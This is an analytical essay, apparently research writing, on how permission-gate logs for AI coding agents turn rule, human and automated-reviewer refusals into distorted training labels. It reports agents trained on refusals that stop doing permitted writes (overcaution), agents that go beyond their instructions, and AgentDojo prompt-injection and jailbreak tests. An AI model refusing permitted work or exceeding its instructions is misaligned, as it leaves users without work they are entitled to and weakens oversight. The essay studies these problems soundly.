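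According to Anthropic, Claude Code users can attach a comment to a "No" on most prompts, and the software passes it to the agent as the reason for the denial. Such comments would be the best evidence of motive in a log, but they're optional. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) examined code changes proposed by agents, where reviewers can also explain a rejection, and found no clear reason in 68% of the rejected cases sampled.

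Approvals are no easier to interpret. About a fifth of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues approve requests by default, and only 48% believe they read them carefully. A single "Yes" or "No" can't show whether a reviewer considered the request or answered by reflex, though a model of each reviewer's habits might.

### What an automated reviewer's refusal is worth

Both rates needed for the ratio are available for auto mode. In March 2026, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and reported that it blocked 0.4% of safe actions. If we combine that rate with the 89% refusal rate for dangerous actions from August and the same assumed base rate, the reviewer would refuse 445 of 500 dangerous actions and 398 of 99,500 safe ones. A refused action would have a 53% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2.3% after a human refusal.

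That comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because the commands in the August study were clearly dangerous. In the March tests, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Using that miss rate lowers the chance that a refused action is dangerous only from 53% to 51%, but it raises the chance that an approved action is dangerous by about half, from 0.055% to 0.086%. The 0.4% figure comes from an earlier version and from one company's staff, and a small change in it would matter more. If it were 2%, the chance that a refused action is dangerous would fall to 18%.

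The automated reviewer's errors are also more systematic than a tired person's. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, so it can't check facts that appear only in the results.

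A human refusal can still contain information that the model lacks. The user who refused `rm -rf results/` knew that it would delete the only copy of some measurements, and no other source in the gate knew this. Which source should prevail depends on what the developer is trying to predict. The automated reviewer's refusals look like better evidence of danger in general, but the person's answer is direct evidence of what this user wanted, which the model can only estimate.

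### Refusals by rules and failed requests

A rule refusal proves that the request matched a pattern. How likely the action was to be dangerous depends on what share of matching requests are dangerous, which the rule doesn't measure. A deny rule for `git push` stops a harmless push to a private branch along with a reckless one. Anthropic points out that it also misses `git -C . push`, which does the same thing but is written differently. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all `.tmp` files in a project. Whether that is safe depends on how the project uses those files, which a pattern can't express.

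Some refusals by blanket settings carry even less information. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, reports that the coding agent OpenCode automatically rejects every approval request when nobody is there to answer, much like Claude Code in its mode for unattended work.

By itself, the refusal of a malformed request doesn't indicate whether the action was dangerous. *Wink* (2026) describes agents in a real programming environment that repeatedly sent invalid parameters to a tool without correcting them. One such episode could add ten refusals to a log, all of them about a field name. The likelihood ratio is 1 as long as agents garble dangerous and safe requests equally often. It would rise slightly if agents made more mistakes in long, complicated commands and those commands were also riskier. Claude Code instead asks the user to approve shell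 commands that it can't fully parse. If the user says no, that is a human refusal, though the user may not have been able to read the command either.

### Saved rules as earlier human judgments

The line between people and rules is less clear when a rule began as somebody's answer to a prompt, because the person approved one command and software determined which others the approval would cover. If a user answers a request to run `npm test` with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the rule `npm test *`, which covers the same command with any additions in all future sessions in that repository. OpenCode widens approvals in a similar way. It uses a dictionary of about 130 commands to determine how much of the text to keep, so permanently approving one commit produces the rule `git commit *`. According to *Harness Engineering*, a language model generated that dictionary.

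The standard Claude Code prompt doesn't offer the opposite choice, "No, and never ask again", so someone has to write a deny rule separately. A saved approval therefore usually begins with a request that a person saw, while a deny rule may reflect a general worry or a company policy rather than a particular request.

Many users write very broad allow rules by hand. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands. It says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad because they allow programs such as `python` or `node`, which can run almost any code. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive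 sessions began with prompts switched off.

Counting each action under these rules as a human approval would be a mistake, because someone who allows every `python` command hasn't judged the scripts that an agent will write next month. The rules also tend to stay in place after the reasons for them are gone, and Wang and colleagues found that only two of the 21 systems they examined offered any way to narrow permissions that had grown too wide.

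People seem reluctant to commit themselves when asked to set rules in advance. Yan had 35 participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. During the simulated day, the "never" rules blocked 31 actions that went beyond the task, and the "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants had judged two examples of each kind beforehand, and some of these came up again during the day, but the rules also covered actions they hadn't yet seen.

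Log entries produced by the same saved rule also aren't statistically independent. When one saved approval leads to 50 more, as in the earlier `npm test` example, a careless first judgment makes all 51 wrong. A deny rule multiplies refusals in the same way. If the user had answered each request separately, they might have paid more attention to some than to others.

A saved rule is therefore best treated as one human judgment about the request the person saw, followed by rule decisions about later requests. It is still fairly good evidence of the person's judgment when a later request is identical and little has changed, but it becomes weaker as the command, the files or the task differ more from the original. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in auto mode. Claude Code still applies narrow allow rules there, but it suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code and sends those commands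 to the automated reviewer. The broad rules apply again when the user switches to another mode, so a rule may approve a `python` command in one session and a model may refuse the same command in the next.

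## What does a model learn when all refusals share one label?

The simplest way to train on an oversight log is to give every refusal the same label, whatever its source. A refusal classifier trained this way learns how often the gate behind the log stopped a given kind of action, not how likely people are to object to it. That rate depends partly on where someone had installed a rule. Reward models have the same problem, which can reverse their ranking of two actions.

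### The pooled rate is a weighted average

Training with the cross-entropy loss moves the classifier's output toward the share of similar requests that ended in refusal. If exactly one source decides each request, that share splits into one term per source:

P(*R* | *x*) = Σₛ P(*s* decides | *x*) × P(*R* | *x*, *s* decides)

Again, *x* describes the request and its context, and the sum runs over the sources *s*. The first factor is the chance that *s* decides this kind of request, and the second is the chance that it then refuses. The equation is the law of total probability, so it holds for any gate and any classifier.

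For a person, the second factor is usually what the developer wants to know. For a deny rule or a format check, it is always 1, because these checks decide a request only by refusing it. They therefore add their whole first factor to the total. In the invented log of 10,000 requests, the format check, the written rules and people contribute one term each:

0.02 × 1 + 0.03 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0785

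This is the refusal rate of nearly 8% given earlier, and almost two thirds of it comes from the first two terms.

The distortion can be much larger for a single command. Suppose a company's agents ask 100 times to push code to a shared branch. Sixty of the requests come from teams with a deny rule, which refuses them all. The other 40 reach people, who refuse four:

0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.64

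People refused 10% of the pushes they saw, but the classifier's best estimate is 64%. The human rate across all 100 pushes would be that high only if people on the teams with the rule refused all 60 of their pushes. Those people might well refuse more than 10%, because a team with a fragile branch has more reason to write such a rule. But even if they refused 30%, the overall human rate would be only 22%.

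The pooled score also depends more on the rule than on people's judgments. It would rise by nine points if the rule covered ten more of the 100 pushes, but by only four if the people who see pushes became twice as strict.

Allow rules, by contrast, lower the pooled refusal rate. If saved approvals let through 90 of 100 `python` commands and people refuse two of the other ten, the pooled rate is 2%, even though people refuse 20% of the commands they review.

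### When the rule goes away

Suppose the company repeals its deny rule, and people on every team would refuse 10% of pushes. A classifier trained on the old log still gives a push a score of 0.64. If it blocks everything that scores above 0.5, it blocks every push, including the 90% that people would have approved. The same happens if a new team that never had the rule uses the classifier. The new log then records every push as refused, so a second classifier trained on that log with pooled labels would score pushes even higher.

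How far the error spreads depends on what the description *x* contains. If it contains nothing that hints at the team, the classifier gives every push 0.64. If it includes the team's name, the classifier can learn to give 1.0 to teams with the rule and 0.10 to the others, which is accurate until the rules change. Most logs probably fall between these cases, because file paths and branch names partly reveal the team. A new team could then get a high score because its repository resembles those of teams with the rule.

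Something very similar has happened in medical imaging. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1% at the NIH. A network could tell where an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, helped by metal markers that technicians place in the image. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random image with pneumonia ranks above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing). Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

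They then built training sets that differed only in how much pneumonia each hospital contributed:

| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC on new images from the same hospitals | AUC at a third hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The unequal data raised the internal score because the network could use the hospital as a shortcut. The third hospital system had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the fall from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be due to chance.

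Testing a refusal classifier on held-out requests from the same log would mislead a developer in the same way. The score of 0.64 would match the test data almost perfectly, because the same rules produced the training and test labels. The developer would find the error only by testing on requests from a team with different rules, or by testing on human decisions separately.

### Hidden context and Borda count

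For a reward model, an unrecorded source is an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context, meaning anything that affects the judgments but is missing from the model's input, such as who judged or what criterion they used. They prove that Bradley-Terry training combines judgments from different hidden contexts by a voting rule called Borda count. An action's Borda count is its average probability of winning a comparison with another action, and the reward model's scores rank actions in the same order as their Borda counts.

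Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When training has reduced the loss as far as possible, a small change in any action's score makes no difference to it. Working this out for an action *a* gives

Borda(*a*) = average over *b* of 1 / [1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))]

The left side is how often *a* wins in the data, and the right side is how often the model predicts *a* wins. Raising *r*(*a*) increases the right side, so an action with more wins must have a higher score. The equation does not depend on who or what produced the wins.

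In this invented example, the hidden context is the source of each comparison, which is either a deny rule or a person. An agent has to get a bug fix to its user's colleagues, and it can push to a separate branch, push to the shared branch, or upload the code to a public website. People always prefer the separate branch to the shared one, and the shared branch to the public website. The deny rule refuses pushes to the shared branch but matches neither of the other actions, so we count those two as tied in comparisons that come from the rule. 60% of comparisons come from the rule and 40% from people.

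| Action | Wins against separate branch | Wins against shared branch | Wins against public upload | Borda count | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate branch | – | 100% | 70% | 85% | 1.38 |
| Public upload | 30% | 60% | – | 45% | 0 |
| Shared branch | 0% | – | 40% | 20% | −0.84 |

(The Borda counts leave out each action's comparison with itself, which doesn't affect the order. We set the upload's score to zero as a reference point.)

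The reward model scores publishing the company's code higher than pushing it to the shared branch, although every person in the data preferred the push. Whoever wrote the rule may never have thought about uploads.

Borda count can contradict the majority. If the rule decides 45% of comparisons, the push beats the upload in 55% of their direct comparisons. The upload still gets the higher Borda count, 34% to 27.5%, because it sometimes ties with the separate branch and the push never does. In this example, the upload has the higher Borda count whenever the rule decides more than 40% of comparisons.

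That threshold depends on which other actions are in the data. The count weights each rival action by how often it appears, as the formula in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can change the scores, and language models produce many of them. If the data contained ten slightly different ways of pushing to a separate branch, the upload would overtake the shared branch once the rule decided about 14% of comparisons. An agent that keeps rewording a request could easily create such duplicates.

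Training an agent on these scores can make a small error much larger. In the standard method, the agent's final probability of choosing an action is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(β*r*), where *r* is the action's score and β sets how strongly training follows it. If the upload and the push were equally likely at first, the upload ends up 2.3 times as likely as the push at β = 1 and about 67 times as likely at β = 5. The agent would still choose the separate branch most often, so the error matters mainly when that option isn't available. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) derives the same Borda ordering for direct preference optimization, which trains the agent straight from the pairs, so skipping the reward model doesn't help.

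Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the hidden context is independent of which two actions are being compared. This assumption fails in a real oversight log, because the action at the gate helps determine the source of the decision. A deny rule, for example, refuses every push it matches but no uploads. Pairs built from an agent's retries are also not a random sample of possible comparisons. The exact Borda ordering may therefore not hold. But a sufficiently flexible reward model still learns scores that make each action's predicted wins equal its actual wins, and beating an action that a rule refused counts as much as beating one that a person refused.

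Pairs also don't record how much a decision mattered. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, although the few students who need it would gain far more than the others would lose. They prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank options correctly by average benefit, even with unlimited data. When the user's refusal saves the only copy of last week's measurements, an oversight log records one refusal, just as it does when a rule stops a harmless push.

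### Pooling two criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues also used real data to measure the effect of pooling. They took a public Anthropic dataset in which people had judged about half of the pairs of replies by which was more helpful, and the rest by which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on all the data, without labels showing which criterion applied. Then they tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply.

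The model trained on helpfulness rated the harmful reply above a safe one for 52% of jailbreaks, the model trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the model trained on the pooled data for 25%. The pooled model was nearly as good as the helpfulness model at recognizing helpful replies (68% accuracy against 73%), while the harmlessness model was no better than guessing. Pooling therefore produced a usable compromise, but the mix of data determined how often the model rated harmful replies above safe ones, and a different mix would presumably have changed that rate.

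The pooling also had a measurable effect. In a variant trained to give each reply a range of scores instead of one, the text of the reply explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two together. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning that something important is missing from the input, though it wouldn't show what.

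### WildReward: complaints about justified assistant refusals

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most striking example of how even a small number of labels can matter. It studies assistant refusals, so it is only indirect evidence about gates. The researchers trained reward models on real conversations, treating each user's next message as a judgment of the chatbot's previous reply. A language model sorted these messages into levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection to thanks.

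Some users complained when the chatbot had rightly declined a harmful request, and the sorting labeled those replies negative. Peng and colleagues had the language model recheck the negative labels for cases in which the chatbot had declined a harmful request. This corrected about 572 labels in a dataset of about 186,000, or 0.3%.

They then tested a reward model with 4 billion parameters on pairs of replies. For some prompts the better reply was to decline, and for harmless prompts it was to help. They also tried leaving out a separate step, which had relabeled about 12,300 neutral cases as positive:

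| Steps applied to the training data | Accuracy on prompts that should be declined | Accuracy on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 39.7% | 95.5% |
| Complaints corrected | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Positive cases added | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Both | 90.4% | 72.0% |

With the positive cases included, correcting the complaints raised accuracy on prompts that should be declined from 28.5% to 90.4%. It also lowered accuracy on harmless prompts from 97.0% to 72.0%, meaning the corrected model preferred declining for 28% of them. Peng and colleagues concentrate on the gain, but the loss is serious because a chatbot trained on the corrected model would probably turn away many ordinary requests.

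The correction made the model favor declining more. The uncorrected model preferred an answer to a refusal on almost every prompt, which made it look excellent on harmless ones. The correction also seems to have improved the model's judgment. The average of the two accuracies rose from 63% to 81%. Under the usual bell-curve model of such choices, changing only how readily the model declines could have raised the average to about 74% at most.

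The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. On prompts that should be declined, the correction added 62 points with the extra positive cases but only 29 without them. Peng and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so some of that difference may be chance. They also describe the uncorrected model both as trained without the 572 cases and as trained with the wrong labels on them. If the cases were missing, the experiment shows the benefit of adding good examples more than the harm of mislabeling them.

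One likely reason 0.3% of the labels could matter so much is that they made up a large part of the evidence about declining harmful requests, since few users thank a chatbot for refusing. Similarly, a deny rule may account for a tiny share of a log and still supply most of the evidence about one command.

Whether the complaints were errors depends on what the reward model is for. They were a correct record of how satisfied users were, and wrong only as a measure of whether the chatbot should have declined. Likewise, the rule refusals in the push example are a correct record of what the gate did but a poor measure of what people wanted.

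### Would more data or a larger model solve this?

An obvious objection is that large datasets always contain mistakes, and that models learn well despite them. This is true of some mistakes. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, work out which ones. Let *h* be the rate at which people would refuse a type of request, *u* the chance that a human refusal turns into an approval in the data, and *v* the chance that a human approval turns into a refusal. The rate in the data is then

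(1 − *u*) × *h* + *v* × (1 − *h*)

Suppose a faulty system flips 20% of all labels at random, in both directions. A human refusal rate of 10% becomes 26%, which is still below half, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decision as before. Menon and colleagues prove that the decision never changes if flips are equally likely in both directions and affect fewer than half of the labels for each type of request. This guarantee holds only for a threshold of 0.5. A classifier that sends any request scoring above 0.2 to a person would now send these requests too.

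A deny rule turns approvals into refusals and never the reverse, so *u* is 0 and *v* is 0.60 for the shared branch. The recorded refusal rate is therefore 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.64. More data makes the estimate of this rate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 10%. The standard error is about five percentage points with 100 pushes and about half a point with 10,000.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model still orders actions correctly if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every action. A rule against pushes violates this condition because it affects only pushes. More data or a more flexible model wouldn't remove the Borda effect either, since the proof by Halpern and colleagues already assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give any action any score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general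 point that pooling many people's comparisons doesn't recover a neutral human preference, because the result depends on the sampling, the assumed model and the loss.

Human decisions can contain errors of this kind too. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that the effects of stress on data labelers cancel out if they vary independently around a stable preference, but not if working conditions push many labelers the same way. They present no measurements. If the lower refusal rate among Anthropic's testers late in a session reflects fatigue, it would be an example, because adding more tired testers would not correct it.

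Experiments with deliberately damaged labels give mixed results:

- *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models coped well with a systematic shift in ratings. Average accuracy on one benchmark stayed between 81% and 85%, compared with 84% for clean data. Random labels did more damage, and a model trained only on random labels scored 53%, close to guessing.
- *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) found the reverse in a model that combines scores from several AI judges. With random noise in 30% of the training data, it still explained more than half of the variation in ratings. With systematic distortions in 50% of the data, it explained less than 40%. The amounts of damage differ, so the comparison is rough.

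The first result makes sense if the shift affects all ratings alike, because a reviewer who is equally harsh about everything still ranks actions in the same order. A deny rule changes the order because it penalizes only one kind of action.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison between better labels and a larger model. Some participants judged whether an item, such as an online comment, broke a rule. Others reported only whether it had the features the rule prohibits, and the researchers derived the verdict from those answers. Models trained on the derived verdicts were worse at predicting the direct judgments. The loss was comparable to adding 20–40% random label noise or removing 50–95% of the data. For online comments, switching to a larger model improved accuracy by 2.1%, while training the smaller model on direct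 judgments improved it by 5.5%. These were small language models by current standards, and which of the two did better varied between training runs, so the exact figures may not carry over.

A larger model would be better at working out from file paths and branch names which teams have the rule, so it could give teams without the rule a score near 0.10. But it would still predict 1.0 for teams with the rule, whatever people there think, and its estimates would be out of date as soon as someone changed a rule.

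A developer who knows how often the rule decided can reverse the calculation. Subtracting 0.60 from 0.64 and dividing by 0.40 gives the human rate of 10%, if people on both kinds of team judge alike. This calculation requires the log to record the source of each decision. It also fails if every team has the rule, because the log then contains no human decisions about pushes.

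## What does a model learn from the refusals of written rules?

Pooled labels are misleading when rule refusals are counted as people's opinions. But a developer may also want an agent to learn the rules, so that it stops requesting actions the gate will refuse. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, trained agents on rule refusals alone. Afterwards the agents broke the rules far less often, partly because they stopped using some of the tools the rules covered.

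### A gate compiled from a written policy

Yu worked with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out everyday tasks while some of the text it reads contains an attacker's instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For example, an agent paying a bill might find an instruction in the file to send money to a stranger.

AgentDojo has no security policy of its own, so Yu wrote a one-page policy for each of three areas: banking, travel and workspace (email, calendar and files). A compiler that Yu built with two colleagues turned these pages into ten machine-readable rules. Within the compiler, a language model proposed rules in five separate attempts, a majority vote kept the ones that recurred, and automatic checks repaired or rejected defective ones. The finished gate is an ordinary program that doesn't use a language model and always gives the same answer to the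 same request.

Each rule lists the tools it guards and a condition:

- The gate refuses a payment if the user never named the recipient and the recipient doesn't appear in the account's past transactions.
- It refuses a hotel booking if the user didn't name the hotel.
- In travel tasks, it refuses a new calendar event unless the user asked for some kind of change.

The gate also tracks where text came from. Nothing in a file or email counts as the user's words, so an attacker can't authorize a payment just by writing there that the user wants it.

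### From refusals to training pairs

The agent in the main experiment was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Yu had it attempt each training task several times, with and without attacks, while the gate was switched off. This produced 2,351 recorded runs. Yu then replayed each run by applying the gate's rules to the stored requests, and counted the calls the gate would have refused. A run with at least one such call is a violating run. AgentDojo separately reports whether the agent completed the user's task.

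Yu first trained the agent to imitate 158 runs that completed the task without a violation. Preference training followed, using direct preference optimization on 113 pairs of runs at the same task. The preferred run in each pair was again a success without a violation. The rejected run contained a violation, and Yu cut it off right after the message with the first refused call, so that the example ended at the mistake. (Yu also combines task success and violations into a single reward, but didn't train on it directly.)

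If *c* is the preferred run and *j* the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(*c*) / π₀(*c*)) − log(π(*j*) / π₀(*j*))])

Here π(*c*) is the probability that the agent in training produces run *c*, and π₀(*c*) is the same probability before preference training began. The function σ(*z*) is 1 / [1 + exp(−*z*)], and β was 0.1. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred run becomes more likely or the rejected run less likely. Yu added a smaller term that rewards imitating the preferred run.

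This loss does not include the rule that matched or the condition it checked. An agent can reduce the loss by avoiding only payments to strangers or by avoiding all payments.

### What the refusals added

Preference training might improve an agent for reasons unrelated to the rules. Yu therefore trained more agents with the same preferred runs and settings, changing only how the rejected runs were chosen. Each agent then attempted new tasks under attack, with the gate switched off, in about 240 runs.

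| Rejected runs used in training | Share of them that violate a rule | Violating runs | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | – | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| None (imitation only) | – | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| Failures without a violation | 0% | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Failures of any kind | 55% | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 54% | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
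| Runs the gate would have stopped | 100% | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

The trained agent committed fewer violations when the rejected runs contained more of them. When the rejected runs contained none, preference training did no better than imitation. This is good evidence that the refusals taught the agent something specific. The number of pairs doesn't explain the result, because the violation-free control also had 73 pairs, and an agent trained on 73 of the gate's pairs did better than one trained on the full set, at 6.2%.

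Using the gate only to filter successful runs did little to reduce violations. Agents that imitated all successful runs violated a rule in 30.8% of runs, compared with 28.8% for agents that imitated only the rule-abiding ones. Most successful runs already followed the rules, so the gate's refusals were informative mainly as examples of what to avoid.

The fall from 31.9% to 20.2% to 10.3% makes the effect of the violations look steadier than it was. Yu cut the gate's rejected runs at the refused call but cut the control groups' rejected runs at a random point. In a single training run with random cuts throughout, the figures were 32.3%, 19.5% and 16.9%. So most of the improvement came from having any violations among the rejected runs. Cutting at the refused call seems to have helped too, but Yu's estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

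The same gate chose the training examples and measured the result, so the 10.3% figure measures how well the agent learned to follow the gate's rules. By AgentDojo's count of successful attacks, which is more independent, rejecting runs in which the attack had succeeded worked just as well (0.4%) as rejecting runs the gate would have stopped (0.5%). The gate's extra reduction in violating runs, from 22.0% to 10.3%, therefore came almost entirely from avoiding calls that broke a rule without completing an attack. Some of those calls may have been failed attempts to follow an attacker's instructions, and others harmless actions that a rule forbade.

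The effect of training carried over to new situations. With a differently worded attack, the share of runs that violated the policy fell from 37.7% to 11.0%. On workspace tasks, training an agent only on banking and travel reduced that share from 34.8% to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% of an agent trained on all three. The improvement came mainly from tools that workspace shares with travel. Runs with a forbidden email fell from 16.1% to zero, but runs with a forbidden file deletion, which is possible only in workspace, rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. Yu also wrote some of the policies with AgentDojo's attacks in mind, so the test is less demanding than one based on an unrelated company's policy would be.

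### Tools the agent stopped using

Overall, the trained agent completed slightly more tasks than the untrained one. Even on tasks that require a write, meaning an action that changes something, such as a payment or a booking, the average stayed at about 21%. But that average hides a complete failure in one area. These are the completion rates for tasks requiring a write, from one training run:

| Area | Untrained agent | Agent trained on the gate's refusals |
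|---|---|---|
| Banking | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Travel | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Workspace | 12.9% | 23.7% |

The travel figure comes from only two tasks, each run against seven attacks, and successes fell from nine of 14 runs to none. Both tasks require creating a calendar event, which the trained agent never did. The gate's strictness explains only part of this drop, because the untrained agent still completed three of 14 runs (21.4%) with the gate switched on. Training on the refusals therefore removed more useful behavior than the refusals alone would have.

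Counts of individual calls show the same pattern. Per 100 runs:

| Tool | Forbidden calls, before and after | Allowed calls, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Payments (banking) | 91.1 → 0.0 | 24.4 → 2.2 |
| Calendar events (travel) | 21.4 → 0.0 | 16.7 → 0.0 |
| Calendar events (workspace) | 25.8 → 8.6 | 3.2 → 0.0 |
| New files (workspace, no rule) | 0.0 → 0.0 | 8.4 → 8.0 |

The agent kept creating files, which no rule restricted, but mostly stopped using the guarded tools. Losing some of the payments did no harm, because the rules allow any payment to a recipient in the account's history, even one that an attacker requested.

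Yu also placed the agents in 41 situations where they could use a guarded tool on either a permitted or a forbidden target. The untrained agent chose the forbidden target 23 times and the permitted one eight times, and held back ten times. The trained agent never chose the forbidden target, chose the permitted one ten times and held back 31 times. All ten permitted actions were payments or emails, so for those tools the agent had learned at least part of the rule's condition. It never booked a hotel or created a calendar event, whether permitted or not. (Thirteen of the situations began with conversations that had also appeared among its rejected runs, so the test is somewhat easy.)

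A second, smaller model showed a clearer trade-off between compliance and task completion. The share of its runs with violations fell from 37.3% to 10.2%, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 48.6% to 38.0%.

The most extreme case came from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an airline's agent helps a simulated customer. Yu took the labels from 16 hand-written rules instead of compiled ones. After preference training, the agent made no writes in 60 simulated conversations, so there were none from which to calculate a violation rate. A control agent, whose rejected runs Yu had chosen without the rules, made 0.40 writes per conversation.

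The inactive agent completed 31.7% of the tasks. The benchmark compares the airline's final database with the expected one, so these must have been tasks in which nothing needed to change. The agent had completed 40.0% before preference training, although its earlier training data included some of the test tasks. The original, untrained model completed 21.7%. A developer comparing the final agent with the original on violations and completed tasks would have seen an improvement on both, and would have noticed the inactivity only by counting database writes.

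### The coverage condition

According to Yu, a guarded action must appear in both permitted and forbidden contexts for the agent to learn where the boundary lies. Suppose every payment in the training data goes to an unknown recipient, and the gate refuses them all. The rules "never pay strangers" and "never pay anyone" both fit this data perfectly. They differ only on payments to known recipients, and the data contains none, so it provides no evidence for choosing between them.

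The counts in Yu's data mostly fit this explanation. The training runs contained 81 legitimate uses of the file-creation tool, and the agent kept using it. No rule-abiding training run contained a payment that the gate approved, and the agent almost stopped making payments. This explanation doesn't predict the few permitted payments that the agent still made in the 41 test situations, perhaps by extending what it had learned about other tools.

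Coverage wasn't enough in the travel tasks. The data contained 25 legitimate calendar events, but the agent still stopped creating them. Yu tried to correct the balance by capping each tool's rejected runs at twice its legitimate uses. This raised the overall share of completed tasks to 43.9%, with violating runs at 11.0%, but the agent still completed none of the travel tasks that required a write.

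One reason is that coverage depends on the gate as well as the data, since a legitimate action that the gate refuses by mistake can't become a preferred example. The form of the training probably matters too, because each pair compares two whole runs. The agent has to learn from many messages which detail made the difference, and 25 legitimate calls may be too few for that.

A simple deny rule fails the coverage condition by design. If a team forbids `git push`, its oversight log contains no permitted pushes, so "never push" is the correct lesson for that team, though not for teams without the rule. A model is more likely to learn the wrong lesson from a conditional rule, such as by treating a ban on pushes to the shared branch as a ban on every push. Developers can check for this risk before training by counting how often the gate approved and refused each guarded action, though Yu's travel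 result means that good counts don't rule it out.

### When the rule refused what the user had asked for

In Yu's training data, 570 runs completed the user's task, and 71 of these contained a call that the gate would have refused. In 45 of those 71, the agent also did something an attacker wanted. In the other 26, the refused call was the action the user had requested.

These mistakes came from conditions that only approximate the policy. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the account number is in the bill rather than the user's message, so the gate treats the recipient as unknown and refuses the payment. In three workspace tasks, the gate refuses calendar events or a shared file because the user hadn't stated the title, the participants or the file's identifier. The gate similarly refused a write in one of the two travel test tasks that required one. The user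 had asked to "add an event", but the rule checks for twelve request words or phrases, such as "schedule" and "change", and "add" isn't among them.

The 26 cases come only from successful runs, where a mistaken refusal is most likely to show up. Most refusals happened in other runs, so these cases don't mean that 37% of the gate's refusals are wrong.

None of the 26 became a rejected example, because a pair also needs a rule-abiding success at the same task and these tasks had none. But they couldn't become preferred examples either. The bill task supplied the only successful payments in the data, so the gate's mistake left payments with no coverage. An ordinary oversight log would offer less protection against mistaken refusals. If a developer paired each refused action with whatever the agent did next, the requested payment would become an example of what to avoid.

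The gate also allowed actions it should have refused. The travel rule for calendar events checks only that the user asked for some change, not which change, so an attacker's calendar event passed in one test with the gate running. The gate never counts such events as violations, so training on its refusals can't teach the agent to avoid them.

Yu recommends replaying the untrained agent's runs before training and looking for refusals of writes the user requested. A benchmark's task definition shows which writes those are, but in a real log someone would have to infer them from the conversation.

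### Would it help to give the reason?

One possible remedy is to train on the reason for a refusal as well as the refusal, so that the model can tell "never pay strangers" from "never pay anyone". Yu didn't test this, and the closest experiment concerns assistant refusals.

Safety training often uses replies that open with a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then explain why. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the two parts. They trained four small language models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only the form of the replies to the harmful ones. Then they tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound similar, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?" These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with separate figures for the two sets of harmful requests:

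| Reply to harmful requests in training | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase only | 46% | 3% and 2% |
| Stock phrase, then reason | 40% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason only | 65% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 63% | 3% and 2% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 75% | 4% and 5% |

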